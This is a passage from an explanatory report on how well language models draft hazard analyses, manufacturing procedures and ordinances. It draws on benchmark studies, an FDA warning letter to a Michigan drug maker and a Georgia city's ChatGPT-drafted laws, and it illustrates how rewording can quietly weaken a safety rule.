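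Other STPA tests gave less favorable results. Siddique cites work by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT running GPT-4. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method on their own. They found weaknesses in both models' analyses, although ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive. The tests used different systems and graders, so the rise from a half to 78% does not measure progress.

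Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues pointed out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) that researchers had used AI tools to analyse aircraft and infusion pumps but had never analysed the tools themselves. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or fail to record which model wrote what. The team built an STPA tool and ran it on a description of its own design, which they call meta-STPA.

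The tool guards against one kind of omission. Ordinary software, not the model, creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a combination unnoticed. But the model also writes the list of controllers that the software uses to create the entries. If the model leaves out the person who maintains the pressure gauge, the software creates no entries for that person. The tool also recorded eight cut-off answers from one model as "not applicable". The log shows that they were cut off, but a reviewer who doesn't open it could think the model had judged that no unsafe control action applied.

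Tetteh and colleagues first ran the tool on three ordinary systems: emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. With identical settings, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Three other companies' models fell in between. Nobody checked how many of the 183 were real or how many GPT-4o had missed, so the counts measure only the volume of output. Still, the choice of model can change the length of a hazard analysis fourfold, and a company that accepted the first draft would not see that difference.

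For the self-analysis, the researchers checked whether the models' output mentioned eight rules for running such a tool, such as logging every request and recording the model's version. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version together covered three. The Claude models also covered all eight for another AI tool, a code-review assistant whose description did not mention logging or version records.

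A program searched for keywords to decide whether an analysis covered a rule, so the scores measure whether a topic was mentioned, not whether the analysis handled it correctly. In a control test on the braking system, the program wrongly credited one analysis with covering a rule because the analysis contained a phrase about reporting failures before release. The scores also depended on the amount of text. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, coverage by the GPT-4o pair rose from three rules to eight.

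Tetteh and colleagues are unusually open about such problems. In an early run, coverage jumped when they gave the models their fullest set of written instructions. When they repeated the experiment with fixed settings, the jump disappeared, and the models covered three rules with the full set compared with six with no instructions. They also state that no practising safety engineer has graded the tool's analyses.

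### HAZOP, failure modes and car risk ratings

Models have scored lower on HAZOP, a method that works through deviations from normal operation. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) describes a test of four leading models. Siddique reports that between 19% and 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. At those rates, a reviewer would have to reject about two to four scenarios for each one worth keeping. The paper recommends better prompts, training on material from the field and stronger reasoning.

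Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and scores each failure by severity, frequency and ease of detection. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models speed up the writing and suggest failures that engineers can add, but they score inconsistently and people need to validate their output. Engineers use the scores to decide which failures to deal with first, so an inconsistent score can push a real danger down the list.

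The largest of these tests concerns cars. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver or others can avoid harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level, from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A, B and C to D, the strictest. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate as much of this work as possible with a model and concluded that expert review "remains crucial".

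Two years later, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 cases from industrial project records. Certified engineers had already written the analysis for these cases. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, speed and traffic varied. The models received three worked examples before each case.

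The main score for the safety levels was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and then averages across levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of a possible 1. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, for example that a large speed difference between two vehicles means high severity. The rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, they scored higher than 13 of the 18.

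Plain accuracy looks better, at 53% for the best result, but a model can raise its accuracy by choosing QM often, because QM is common in the records. This happened when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The share of level A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for level C, the strictest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A false QM has much the same effect as omitting the hazard, because although the hazard is still on the list, no special safety requirement follows from it.

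Models also overstated risk. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and arrived at level B. The model agreed on severity and exposure but rated the situation very hard to control, which raised it to level D. This kind of error wastes money rather than endangering people, but it would also make it harder for engineers to see which requirements matter most.

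Wu and colleagues conclude that models rate risk poorly but write plausible descriptions of hazards, though their scores support only part of the second claim. Most combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for identifying the people at risk. The best score for the chain of events that leads to the hazard was 0.20. The researchers read the errors and found that the models usually recognized the malfunction but left out details such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

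The paper's example is less clear than that summary. The engineers' version has a car going downhill, 33 metres behind another vehicle. The model's version puts the car on a straight road and omits both the slope and the distance. The printed scenario includes the distance but not the slope, so the model may never have received the slope. However, it added "straight" without any basis.

Models also struggled with numerical risk assessment in a separate study by Collier and colleagues, which Siddique cites, though they did an adequate job of thinking up hazards. A model's list of hazards may therefore be worth reading even when it ranks them poorly.

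### Writing a rule is a different task

After a hazard analysis, someone must turn a finding such as "the feed line can refill the vessel" into an instruction that names an actor, an action, a condition and a limit. Wu and colleagues tested a small part of this task by asking the models to write a safety goal for each hazardous event, meaning the top-level requirement that should prevent it. Another model graded how well each goal preserved the engineers' intention, and the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.56 out of 1. Models that were more accurate on safety levels also scored higher on safety goals, so the scores may mainly reflect whether a model recognized that a case needed a goal.

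Software can check the form of a rule more easily than its content. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built flags vague words such as "adequate" and "timely" and requires each constraint to name who is responsible. Such checks could catch two of the faulty versions of the hatch clause, the one that sets the limit at "a safe pressure" and the one that does not say who isolates the valve. They could not detect that the isolation step was missing, because a procedure can omit that step and still be specific.

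Drafts also improved in one test when the model was given detailed instructions. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests that were likely to provoke faults, such as invented citations or missing types of unsafe control action, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 with no special instructions, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 rules written for hazard analysis. The researchers wrote both the rules and the marking scheme, so part of the gain may come from the rules matching what the scheme rewarded. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that telling a model exactly what a good constraint contains helps a company much more than telling it to be careful.

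*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) covers a wider range of engineering documents. The researchers gave three models 52 requests each under three prompt designs. They compared the nine resulting sets with a human expert's documents, using a score for how closely machine-written text resembles human writing, and then read the closest set, which Claude had written. It was close to the expert's work on some tasks, but they also found three types of failure, which often occurred together. A blind comparison like the one used at the Department of Transportation could miss such failures.

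Tests of safety knowledge are a different kind of evidence. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces LabSafety Bench, which uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios to test whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. The paper concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

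A multiple-choice question about a pressurized vessel already draws attention to the pressure. A model asked to "explain how to clean the reactor" has to identify the hazard without that hint. A high score on a knowledge test therefore does not show that the model would include the right precaution in a draft. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails to recognize a hazard when asked about it is unlikely to guard against it unprompted.

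A direct test of a drafted SOP, clinical protocol or regulation would start from a list of the steps and limits the text must contain. Graders would count how many the draft includes, in the right order and with the right binding words. For an SOP, they could also have someone follow the text on a simulator. Hazard analysis scores are a poor substitute for this test because a procedure can describe a danger accurately in its introduction but omit the precaution from its steps.

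### Who graded the answers, and against what

The experiments differ most in how they treat missing items.

| Experiment | Compared with | Graded by | Were missing hazards counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | No reference list | The two researchers | No, they named the dangerous event themselves |
| Qi and colleagues | Published analyses by experts | Two expert teams | Partly, as unsafe control actions missing from the model's list |
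| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, generated items | No reference list | Annotators familiar with STPA | No |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Lists of themes and rules | A keyword program | No, only missing themes and rules |
| Wu and colleagues | Engineers' project records | Label matching and another model | No, every case stated the malfunction |

None of these experiments measures recall as in the 40-hazard example, where a model analyzes an unfamiliar system and someone already knows which hazards it should find. Their high scores mostly reflect precision, the share of the model's entries that are correct, and a reviewer can correct wrong entries by reading the draft.

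The graders could usually see the model's answer while grading, so it was natural to ask whether each entry was plausible. That is an easy test to pass, because many things could plausibly go wrong with an aircraft. A stricter method is to have experts write their own list before they see the model's, which also shows what the model left out. Diemert and Weber reported very high agreement between their two sets of grades, but they measured it after discussing their differences, so it does not show how closely two independent graders would agree.

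Reference lists also have gaps. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which hazards in the *STPA Handbook* could lead to which losses. With only 75 possible pairs, they could calculate recall, and the model found every link in the handbook. Its precision in a radiation therapy example was only 50%, but the researchers found that some of the links counted as errors were right. The handbook had not linked exposing a non-patient to radiation (a hazard) with physical injury to a non-patient (a loss).

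An incomplete reference list can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the 40-hazard example has 10 more hazards that neither the model nor the experts thought of. Measured recall would still be 75%, although the model had found only 30 of 50 hazards, or 60%. A reference list written at Moerdijk before the explosion would have lacked the reaction that caused it, and a model working from the plant's documents would probably have missed that reaction too.

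Even deciding whether two lists contain the same hazard is difficult. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between models because the models had used different names for the same controllers. When the researchers compared entries by meaning instead of shared words, the share that matched rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. A test with a crude matching rule could count dozens of hazards as missing when the model had only worded them differently.

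Siddique goes further and argues that safety analysis is unsuited to benchmarking. He says five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and an unexpected movement of a robot's arm might be minor in a supervised factory but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Wu and colleagues' data are some evidence against this. The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the entries, and the model that graded the written answers agreed closely with certified engineers on a sample of 180. But the reviewers were checking entries from earlier workshops, and each case fixed the malfunction and the setting. Experts may well agree much less on what belongs in a complete analysis than on such narrow questions.

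Tests on textbook examples may also overstate how well models would analyze a company's own systems. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the *STPA Handbook* in training, and the expert analyses that Qi and colleagues used were already public. Diemert and Weber deliberately chose a system that they could describe in everyday words. A company's own reactor, with its local names and undocumented modifications, is probably harder. The models are less likely to have seen the car records, which come from private projects, but Wu and colleagues have now released the data, so future models could train on it.

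The earlier results also come from older models, so GPT-3's errors on a water heater and GPT-4o's errors on wheel brakes do not show what a model cannot do in late 2026. The gap between three and eight rules in the self-analysis suggests that stronger models cover more. The car test is more current because it used models from 2026, although developers have released stronger ones since. To find out whether those newer models also miss fewer hazards, researchers would need to test them on systems without telling them the hazards first.

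## How have errors and omissions reached documents in force?

The tests of hazard analyses went no further than grading the drafts. But a drug company in Michigan used manufacturing documents that AI had written, and a city council in Georgia passed ordinances that ChatGPT had largely written. Outsiders can trace much of the path from prompt to adopted text through a warning letter and a set of chat logs.

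### The requirement Purolea had not heard of

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant in October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter on April 2, 2026. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. An AI agent is a language model that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

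Purolea used AI to write its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records. A specification sets limits for properties such as a drug's strength and purity. A master record gives the recipe and the checks for each batch. Using AI to write all of these documents weakened a safeguard, because a specification should help show whether the procedure worked. If the AI left the same test out of the specification and the procedure, the two would still look consistent.

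The inspectors found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which is the work of showing with evidence that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. For example, a firm that mixes a cream in a large tank might sample the top, middle and bottom over several batches to check that the active ingredient spreads evenly, because testing one jar would not show that.

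FDA regulations require process validation. When inspectors pointed this out to Purolea, the firm replied that it had not known this because its AI agent "never told" it. Someone who knew the regulations could have noticed the omission, but Purolea relied on the agent for that knowledge and had nothing to check the agent's output against. It could hardly have asked the agent to include validation either, because it had not heard of the requirement.

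The firm's explanation is limited evidence, because a company answering its regulator about a violation has a reason to blame its tools. The FDA's letter does not include the prompts or the drafted documents, and it redacts what may be the agent's name. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether someone asked the agent for a full list of legal requirements and got an incomplete one, or whether nobody asked.

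The FDA wrote that a firm that uses AI to create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules, and that Purolea's failure to do so was a violation. It did not object to the use of AI for drafting. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney likewise said that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI.

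If Purolea resumes production, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The quality unit is the part of a drug company that checks procedures, records and products. Because the condition covers recommendations, it also applies to an agent's advice on what the law requires.

The reviewer has to start from the regulations and look for each requirement in the agent's documents to catch the missing validation. The FDA also told Purolea it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which would bring in someone who knows what is required.

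The rest of the letter suggests that the company's problems went well beyond its use of AI. The inspectors saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading dock door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. Purolea released finished drugs without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, some of which carried a high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, and it accepted its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before the drugs went out.

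The AI's omission was at most one cause among several at the drug factory. Faulty drafting doesn't explain the leaves there, and the FDA also found that the quality unit had failed to ensure that the firm established or followed procedures, so even a perfect procedure might have changed little. The firm also had a duty to know the rules, whatever the agent produced. The arrangement at Moerdijk was much the same without AI: inexperienced operators wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety expert reviewed them.

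After Purolea stopped production, some of its unexpired drugs were still on the market, and the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. The agency did not report that any of Purolea's drugs had injured anyone.

### A water ordinance in three minutes

The record from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, is much fuller. Lee Spell, its city manager since 2014, submits draft ordinances (local laws) to the elected council. He gave the reporter Steven Hsieh the complete history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. In Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Hsieh uses that history to trace several adopted texts back to their prompts.

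Spell used ChatGPT for a few sessions a week in 2024 and for several chats almost every weekday by the spring of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. In April 2024, ChatGPT wrote the city's policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. In November 2025, Spell sent ChatGPT a one-sentence request for a policy under Title VI, a federal anti-discrimination law, and the council adopted the result 4–0 four days later. The city had changed only the contact details, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

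Speed alone does not make those policies wrong. A policy that restates a federal duty will look similar in any American city, and a model has probably seen many examples. Local choices are harder for a model to get right, as the city's ordinance on backflow shows. Cities require devices to prevent backflow, the flow of water from a customer's pipes into the public supply, because it can carry contamination.

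In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for a backflow ordinance, again in one sentence. ChatGPT wrote a draft and offered a "fully formatted ordinance", and Spell accepted the offer 40 seconds later. He also said yes to an implementation guide and a resolution setting fees. *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that the whole exchange took three minutes. Two weeks later, the council approved the package almost word for word.

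Hsieh then asked the city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, about the fees. Gaddy did not recognize a $50 inspection fee. He said the $25 annual fee for registering each device was an error, because owners were supposed to pay it only once.

Gaddy had read the ordinance before it went to the council. He may have overlooked the fees, or he may not have read the separate resolution that ChatGPT had offered for them. In either case, the text contained a figure that the city's expert could not explain. Spell's single sentence could hardly have included the city's fee schedule, so ChatGPT had to make up an amount or take one from somewhere else. Gaddy's reported objections are about money, not the parts of the ordinance that protect the water. But a model can fill in a testing interval for a safety device in the same way, and a wrong interval would be harder to notice than a wrong bill.

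Other numbers in Kingsland's ordinances have no clear author. An ordinance on small houses requires them to stand about 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions, and Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. El País reports that when Hsieh asked for the reasoning behind part of a resolution that paused apartment construction, Spell answered that he would have to ask GPT. Possibly nobody in Kingsland ever had a reason for some of these provisions, whereas an engineer once knew the reason for the chemical reactor's valve rule.

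### A county's rules in a city's code

Spell wrote a longer prompt for the data center ordinance, because he had a text to start from. He had heard talk of a possible data center, and Kingsland had no standards for one. On December 23, 2025, he pasted rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, into ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute.

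The resulting ordinance sorted data centers into four sizes. Those of 100,000 square feet or more needed a special land use permit and had to stand at least 500 feet from residential land, or 300 feet in some cases. Noise at the property line could not exceed 65 decibels by day or 55 at night. Operators could run routine generator tests for at most eight hours a month. Cooling systems had to be closed-loop, recirculating the same water instead of evaporating it.

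ChatGPT took the noise limits and the closed-loop rule from DeKalb's draft. Small cities without large legal staffs commonly borrow rules this way, and it can produce better rules than starting from scratch. The problems came from provisions that depended on DeKalb's own districts and departments.

DeKalb County revised its draft several times, and the published versions may differ from the one Spell pasted. In a revision dated three weeks before his prompt, DeKalb County (2025) proposed allowing data centers in four districts, including M-2, whose full name is Heavy Industrial (DeKalb County, *Staff Analysis*, 2026). The cooling rule comes from the county's *Data Center Text Amendment*.

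| Provision | DeKalb County's published drafts | Kingsland's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Where data centers may go | Two office districts, Industrial and Heavy Industrial | Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial, with small centers also allowed as secondary uses in office and institutional zones |
| Cooling | Closed-loop, or other equipment shown to reduce water use | Closed-loop, or an alternative that an engineer certifies saves as much water |
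| Who approves an alternative | The Department of Watershed Management | The city manager |

Kingsland's zoning code reportedly has no Heavy Industrial district. The name probably came from DeKalb's draft, though ChatGPT could also have supplied it, since many cities have such a district. The mistake did limited damage because the clause also named Light Industrial, where developers could still build. If the clause had named only Heavy Industrial, Kingsland would have unintentionally banned large data centers. If the city had later created a Heavy Industrial district for another purpose, the ordinance would have automatically allowed data centers there.

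The approval power is harder to classify. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes it as a power to waive the cooling requirement, but it was narrower than that, because the engineer's certificate limited what the city manager could approve. Still, Kingsland usually leaves this kind of decision to its Planning Commission or council. DeKalb gave it to a department that deals with water, and Kingsland is far smaller and probably has no equivalent. A faithful rewrite therefore had to name some local official instead, and the text that went to the council named the city manager.

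Spell's opening instruction did not ask for the city manager to have the power to grant exceptions. He may have chosen that in a later edit, and a city manager is a reasonable person to handle a technical exception. But a council member who read only the main requirement, closed-loop cooling, would have found it intact and missed who could grant exceptions.

A clerk who copied DeKalb's rules by hand could have made the same mistakes, but the copy would probably have shown signs of its origin, such as the county's name or a reference to a department that Kingsland lacks. ChatGPT's text had a new preamble and looked as if someone had written it for Kingsland, so it lacked the clues that might have prompted a reader to check whether each provision fitted. Before the vote, one council member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that."

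### The hearing that did not happen

Kingsland's council passed the ordinance 3–0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, and the city had not held one.

Eleven days later the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), he wanted about 536 acres rezoned as Light Industrial and another 146 annexed by the city. The commander of the nearby naval submarine base asked the city to pause the request, citing the aquifers, the load on the power grid and dredging.

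In April, Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell about the missing hearing. While drafting an email to her afterwards, he asked ChatGPT to reword it so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. That request drew most of the later press attention, but it did not affect the ordinance, which the council had already passed.

Spell told Hsieh that a hearing may not have been necessary because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. That distinction is weak, since the ordinance decides which zoning districts may contain a data center. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports criticism that the city may also have violated state laws on public meetings. In a notice in early May, the city said it had properly advertised the ordinance, but the notice also included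 Spell's apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight". ChatGPT had drafted the apology, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-made.

Tovey withdrew his request on May 4, and the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days. On May 11, when the ordinance had been in force for nine weeks, the council instead rescinded it 4–0 and decided to refuse data center applications for 365 days.

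The city would still have adopted the ordinance without a hearing if ChatGPT had written it flawlessly, and the same could happen with an ordinance written by a lawyer. But a hearing can also help catch faults in the text, because it gives residents, developers and neighbouring institutions a chance to read the draft and object. Somebody who knew the zoning map might have asked where the Heavy Industrial district was.

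| Fault in Kingsland | Drafting or process? | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly registration fee instead of a single charge | Drafting | The water department's intended fees |
| Heavy Industrial district that reportedly does not exist | Drafting | The city's zoning code |
| City manager approves alternatives to closed-loop cooling | Drafting, unless Spell chose it | A list of who approves other exceptions |
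| No public hearing on the data center ordinance | Process | Georgia's rules for zoning decisions |
| Council not told that ChatGPT wrote the text | Process | A note attached to the draft |

The last row is based on the AI Governance Institute's summary of Hsieh's reporting. According to that summary, Kingsland has no documented policy on the use of AI. Knowing who wrote the data center ordinance might have led the council to ask who had checked it, but would not by itself have corrected the ordinance.

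After Hsieh showed him that entire ordinances came from ChatGPT, Spell replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." He added that when a ChatGPT text needs no editing, the city uses it as written. The AI Governance Institute contrasts the claim of review with sessions that lasted three minutes or less, but session length measures only drafting time. Two weeks passed between the backflow session and the vote, and 11 weeks between the first data center draft and its adoption, which left plenty of time for someone to read both.

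Gaddy's account is better evidence. It supports Spell, since a knowledgeable employee did read the backflow ordinance, but it also shows that such a reading can leave a wrong fee in place. City staff also studied how the data center ordinance fitted the zoning regulations, but concluded that it needed more work only after the council had passed it.

### Works that do not exist

Models also invent sources. ChatGPT referred to a non-existent state law in the Everett police officer's draft policy, and governments have published documents that contain similarly invented sources.

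In 2025 the Australian government published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the review without changing its recommendations, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

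The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a long-term education plan in the same year, and journalists found at least 15 references in it to works that do not exist. One was to a film that a university's style guide uses as a made-up example. A model trained on the guide could have reproduced the reference, but a careless person could also have copied it, so it suggests the use of AI without proving it. South Africa's draft national AI policy, which did not yet bind anyone, also cited non-existent works.

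Unlike an SOP or an ordinance, the consultant's review and the education plan only advise a government, and officials must make further decisions before anyone has to act differently. They are good evidence that invented references can get past an organization's checks before publication, but weaker evidence about operating rules, which often cite nothing.

The harm an invented source does depends on what it is used to support. A false entry in a long bibliography may support nothing. But suppose the hatch procedure allowed the operator to open the vessel at a small remaining pressure and cited a safety standard for that limit. If the standard did not exist, deleting the citation would still leave operators with a dangerous limit that has no basis. Someone who finds an invented source therefore has to check what the author used it to justify. The same question applies to Deloitte's unchanged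 recommendations, which either had enough support from the rest of the review or never depended on the missing works.

### What the prompts left out

The Kingsland prompts show what information the model was not given. In his prompt for the data center ordinance, Spell named the city and the state but did not mention the zoning code, the officials who normally grant exceptions, or the steps a Georgia city must take before it adopts such a rule. His request for a backflow ordinance was a single sentence. Purolea's prompts are not public, but the firm had never heard of process validation, so it could not have asked for it by name.

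A more careful prompt would have helped with some of this. If Spell had pasted in Kingsland's list of zoning districts, ChatGPT would probably have used the right names. If he had asked what a Georgia city must do before adopting the text, a capable model might well have mentioned a hearing. But a user has to suspect a gap to do either, and people turn to a model partly because they lack the expertise to suspect one.

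ChatGPT made this worse in the backflow session by offering to write a fuller ordinance, then the fees, then a guide. Spell could accept each offer in one word, and each acceptance added provisions that nobody at the city had worked out. A water engineer hired to write the same rule would probably have first asked what the city charged for registration.

Newer and better-equipped models can reduce these faults. Spell had a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers. A model that searched the web could have found Kingsland's zoning code and noticed the missing district. It could not have found the registration fee if only Gaddy knew what the city intended and had not written it down. Much of what matters in a plant is likewise known to operators but not written down, such as which gauge is on a line that often blocks.

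Nothing in the finished texts showed what was wrong or missing. An inexperienced human drafter often leaves signs of uncertainty, such as a blank, a question in the margin or an awkward paragraph, and reviewers learn to look there. ChatGPT wrote the wrong fee and the non-existent district in the same confident legal prose as the rest. A staffer at the Department of Transportation's demonstration noticed that the sample notice seemed to lack its binding text, but the staffer knew what such a notice should contain. Purolea lacked that kind of knowledge about drug regulations, and Kingsland's council may have lacked it about data centers.

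Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context." Kingsland's case best fits the last of these failures, because Gaddy had read the backflow ordinance but nobody had adjusted its fees to what the city meant to charge.

### How common are these faults?

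A few exposed cases prove that errors and omissions can reach documents in force. These cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many documents people drafted with a model and how many of those someone checked.

Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used in writing laws. Some refused on grounds of legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Spell, the Kingsland official, sent a complete history, which contained nearly 2,000 conversations. Spell may be unusually open, unusually reliant on ChatGPT, or both, so Kingsland can't be treated as typical of the other governments.

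There is no error rate even for Kingsland. Hsieh writes that some or most of the language in a random recent ordinance probably comes from ChatGPT, but an ordinance that ChatGPT drafted can still be sound. To get a rate, someone would have to check every ordinance that ChatGPT drafted against the city's code, its fees and state law. To tell whether ChatGPT made Kingsland's laws worse, they would also have to check the ordinances that people wrote without it.

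The drug industry has slightly more recorded cases. Purolea's was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* describes the letter as the first enforcement action believed to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency. Both can be true, since a letter can mention AI without treating its use as a violation. Neither shows how many drug firms draft their procedures with AI. The FDA knew about Purolea's AI agents because the firm told FDA inspectors. If a firm with a similar gap didn't disclose its use of AI, the gap would appear in the records as an ordinary violation.

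Known cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to discover. Anyone with a search engine can find out that a cited book does not exist, so invented references are probably overrepresented. Spotting a wrong fee requires knowing the right one, and a missing safety step may stay hidden until an inspector looks for it or an accident reveals it. The omissions that matter most in a safety procedure are therefore likely to be the rarest in news reports, however common they are. Most of the published tests don't fill this gap because they did not count the hazards a model had missed.

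Hsieh cites a Gallup figure that more than 40% of US public sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. That figure covers all tasks, including emails and spreadsheets, so the share who use AI to draft binding rules must be much smaller. But few officials disclose that AI helped write a law they adopted, so most drafts like Kingsland's would go unnoticed, whether or not they contain mistakes.

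## Can drafting by a model shift priorities that nobody decided to change?

Checking the drafts in Kingsland and at Purolea against the city's fee list and the drug regulations could have shown that they were wrong. Other changes are harder to prove wrong, because a rewritten rule can contain no false statement and still protect something different from the original. A priority shift is a change in what a document protects first, or in who may make exceptions, that nobody decided to make. For example, an employee at a plant might ask a model for a friendlier tone, and the model might replace "must" with "should" without anyone weighing the risks. A plant manager who weighs the risks and then makes the same change has made a decision, perhaps a bad one, so that change is not a priority shift.

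### Five ways to change what a rule protects

The smallest change is to the word that makes a step mandatory. Replacing "must" with "should" turns a duty into advice. Dropping the word altogether, as in "the operator isolates the feed valve", leaves a description of what operators do. Adding "must" to every step can also cause harm, because it makes the few steps that prevent accidents harder to pick out.

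Rewording can loosen a requirement without anyone deciding to loosen it, for instance when an inspection "every six months" becomes a "regular" one. Added exceptions can do the same. Few reviewers would object to adding "where practicable" to a required check, because it tends to look like common sense, but the phrase could let a crew skip the check during a rushed restart, when it is hardest to do and may be most needed.

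Authority can also move to another person, as may have happened when Kingsland's ordinance let the city manager approve alternatives to closed-loop cooling. Just adding "or designee" after "supervisor" in an approval rule lets the supervisor hand the decision to whoever is on shift.

The fifth change is to the order of a document's aims. A policy "to protect workers and maintain production" might become one "to maintain production and protect workers", while every instruction below it stays the same. The order matters when the instructions don't cover a situation. The hatch clause, for example, has no instruction for what to do if the pressure won't fall, so the operator has to decide based on the policy's apparent purpose.

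### Three rewrites of the hatch clause

The clause from the invented reactor procedure reads:

> The operator must isolate the feed valve and confirm zero pressure before opening the hatch. Only the shift supervisor may authorize an exception.

Suppose someone asks a model to put it in plainer language. A plausible result, also invented, is:

> Before you open the hatch, you must isolate the feed valve and check that the pressure is at or near zero. Talk to the shift supervisor if you need an exception.

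The operator may now open the hatch with a little pressure left in the vessel. A tenth of a bar above atmospheric pressure pushes a hatch of half a square metre outward with about 5,000 newtons, roughly the weight of half a tonne. The second sentence also replaces the original's requirement for permission with a requirement for a conversation, so an operator who tells the supervisor and goes ahead without waiting for an answer has arguably followed the rule.

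A request to shorten the clause could produce this:

> Isolate the feed valve and confirm zero pressure before opening the hatch, unless otherwise authorized.

This version cuts 23 words to 15 and keeps both safety steps in the same order, but it does not specify who authorizes an exception. A production manager could authorize one by phone, or an operator could authorize one for another operator. Someone could even authorize every opening for the next year in advance.

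The last request comes from a manager who wants the procedure to reflect a campaign against downtime:

> To minimize downtime while working safely, the operator must isolate the feed valve, confirm zero pressure and open the hatch promptly. The shift supervisor or a designee may authorize an exception where these checks would significantly delay production.

Under the new wording, delay is an accepted reason to skip the checks. The original gave no grounds for exceptions, so a supervisor could refuse someone who was running late without contradicting the text. The designee could be the operator who is in a hurry. The new version also drops the word "before", so only the order of the list shows the safe order of the steps.

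All three versions read well, and a program searching them for "feed valve", "zero" and "hatch" would find every term. The new opening phrase reflects the manager's request for less downtime, but nobody asked for a designee or an exception based on delay.

### What happens to certainty, scope and conclusions

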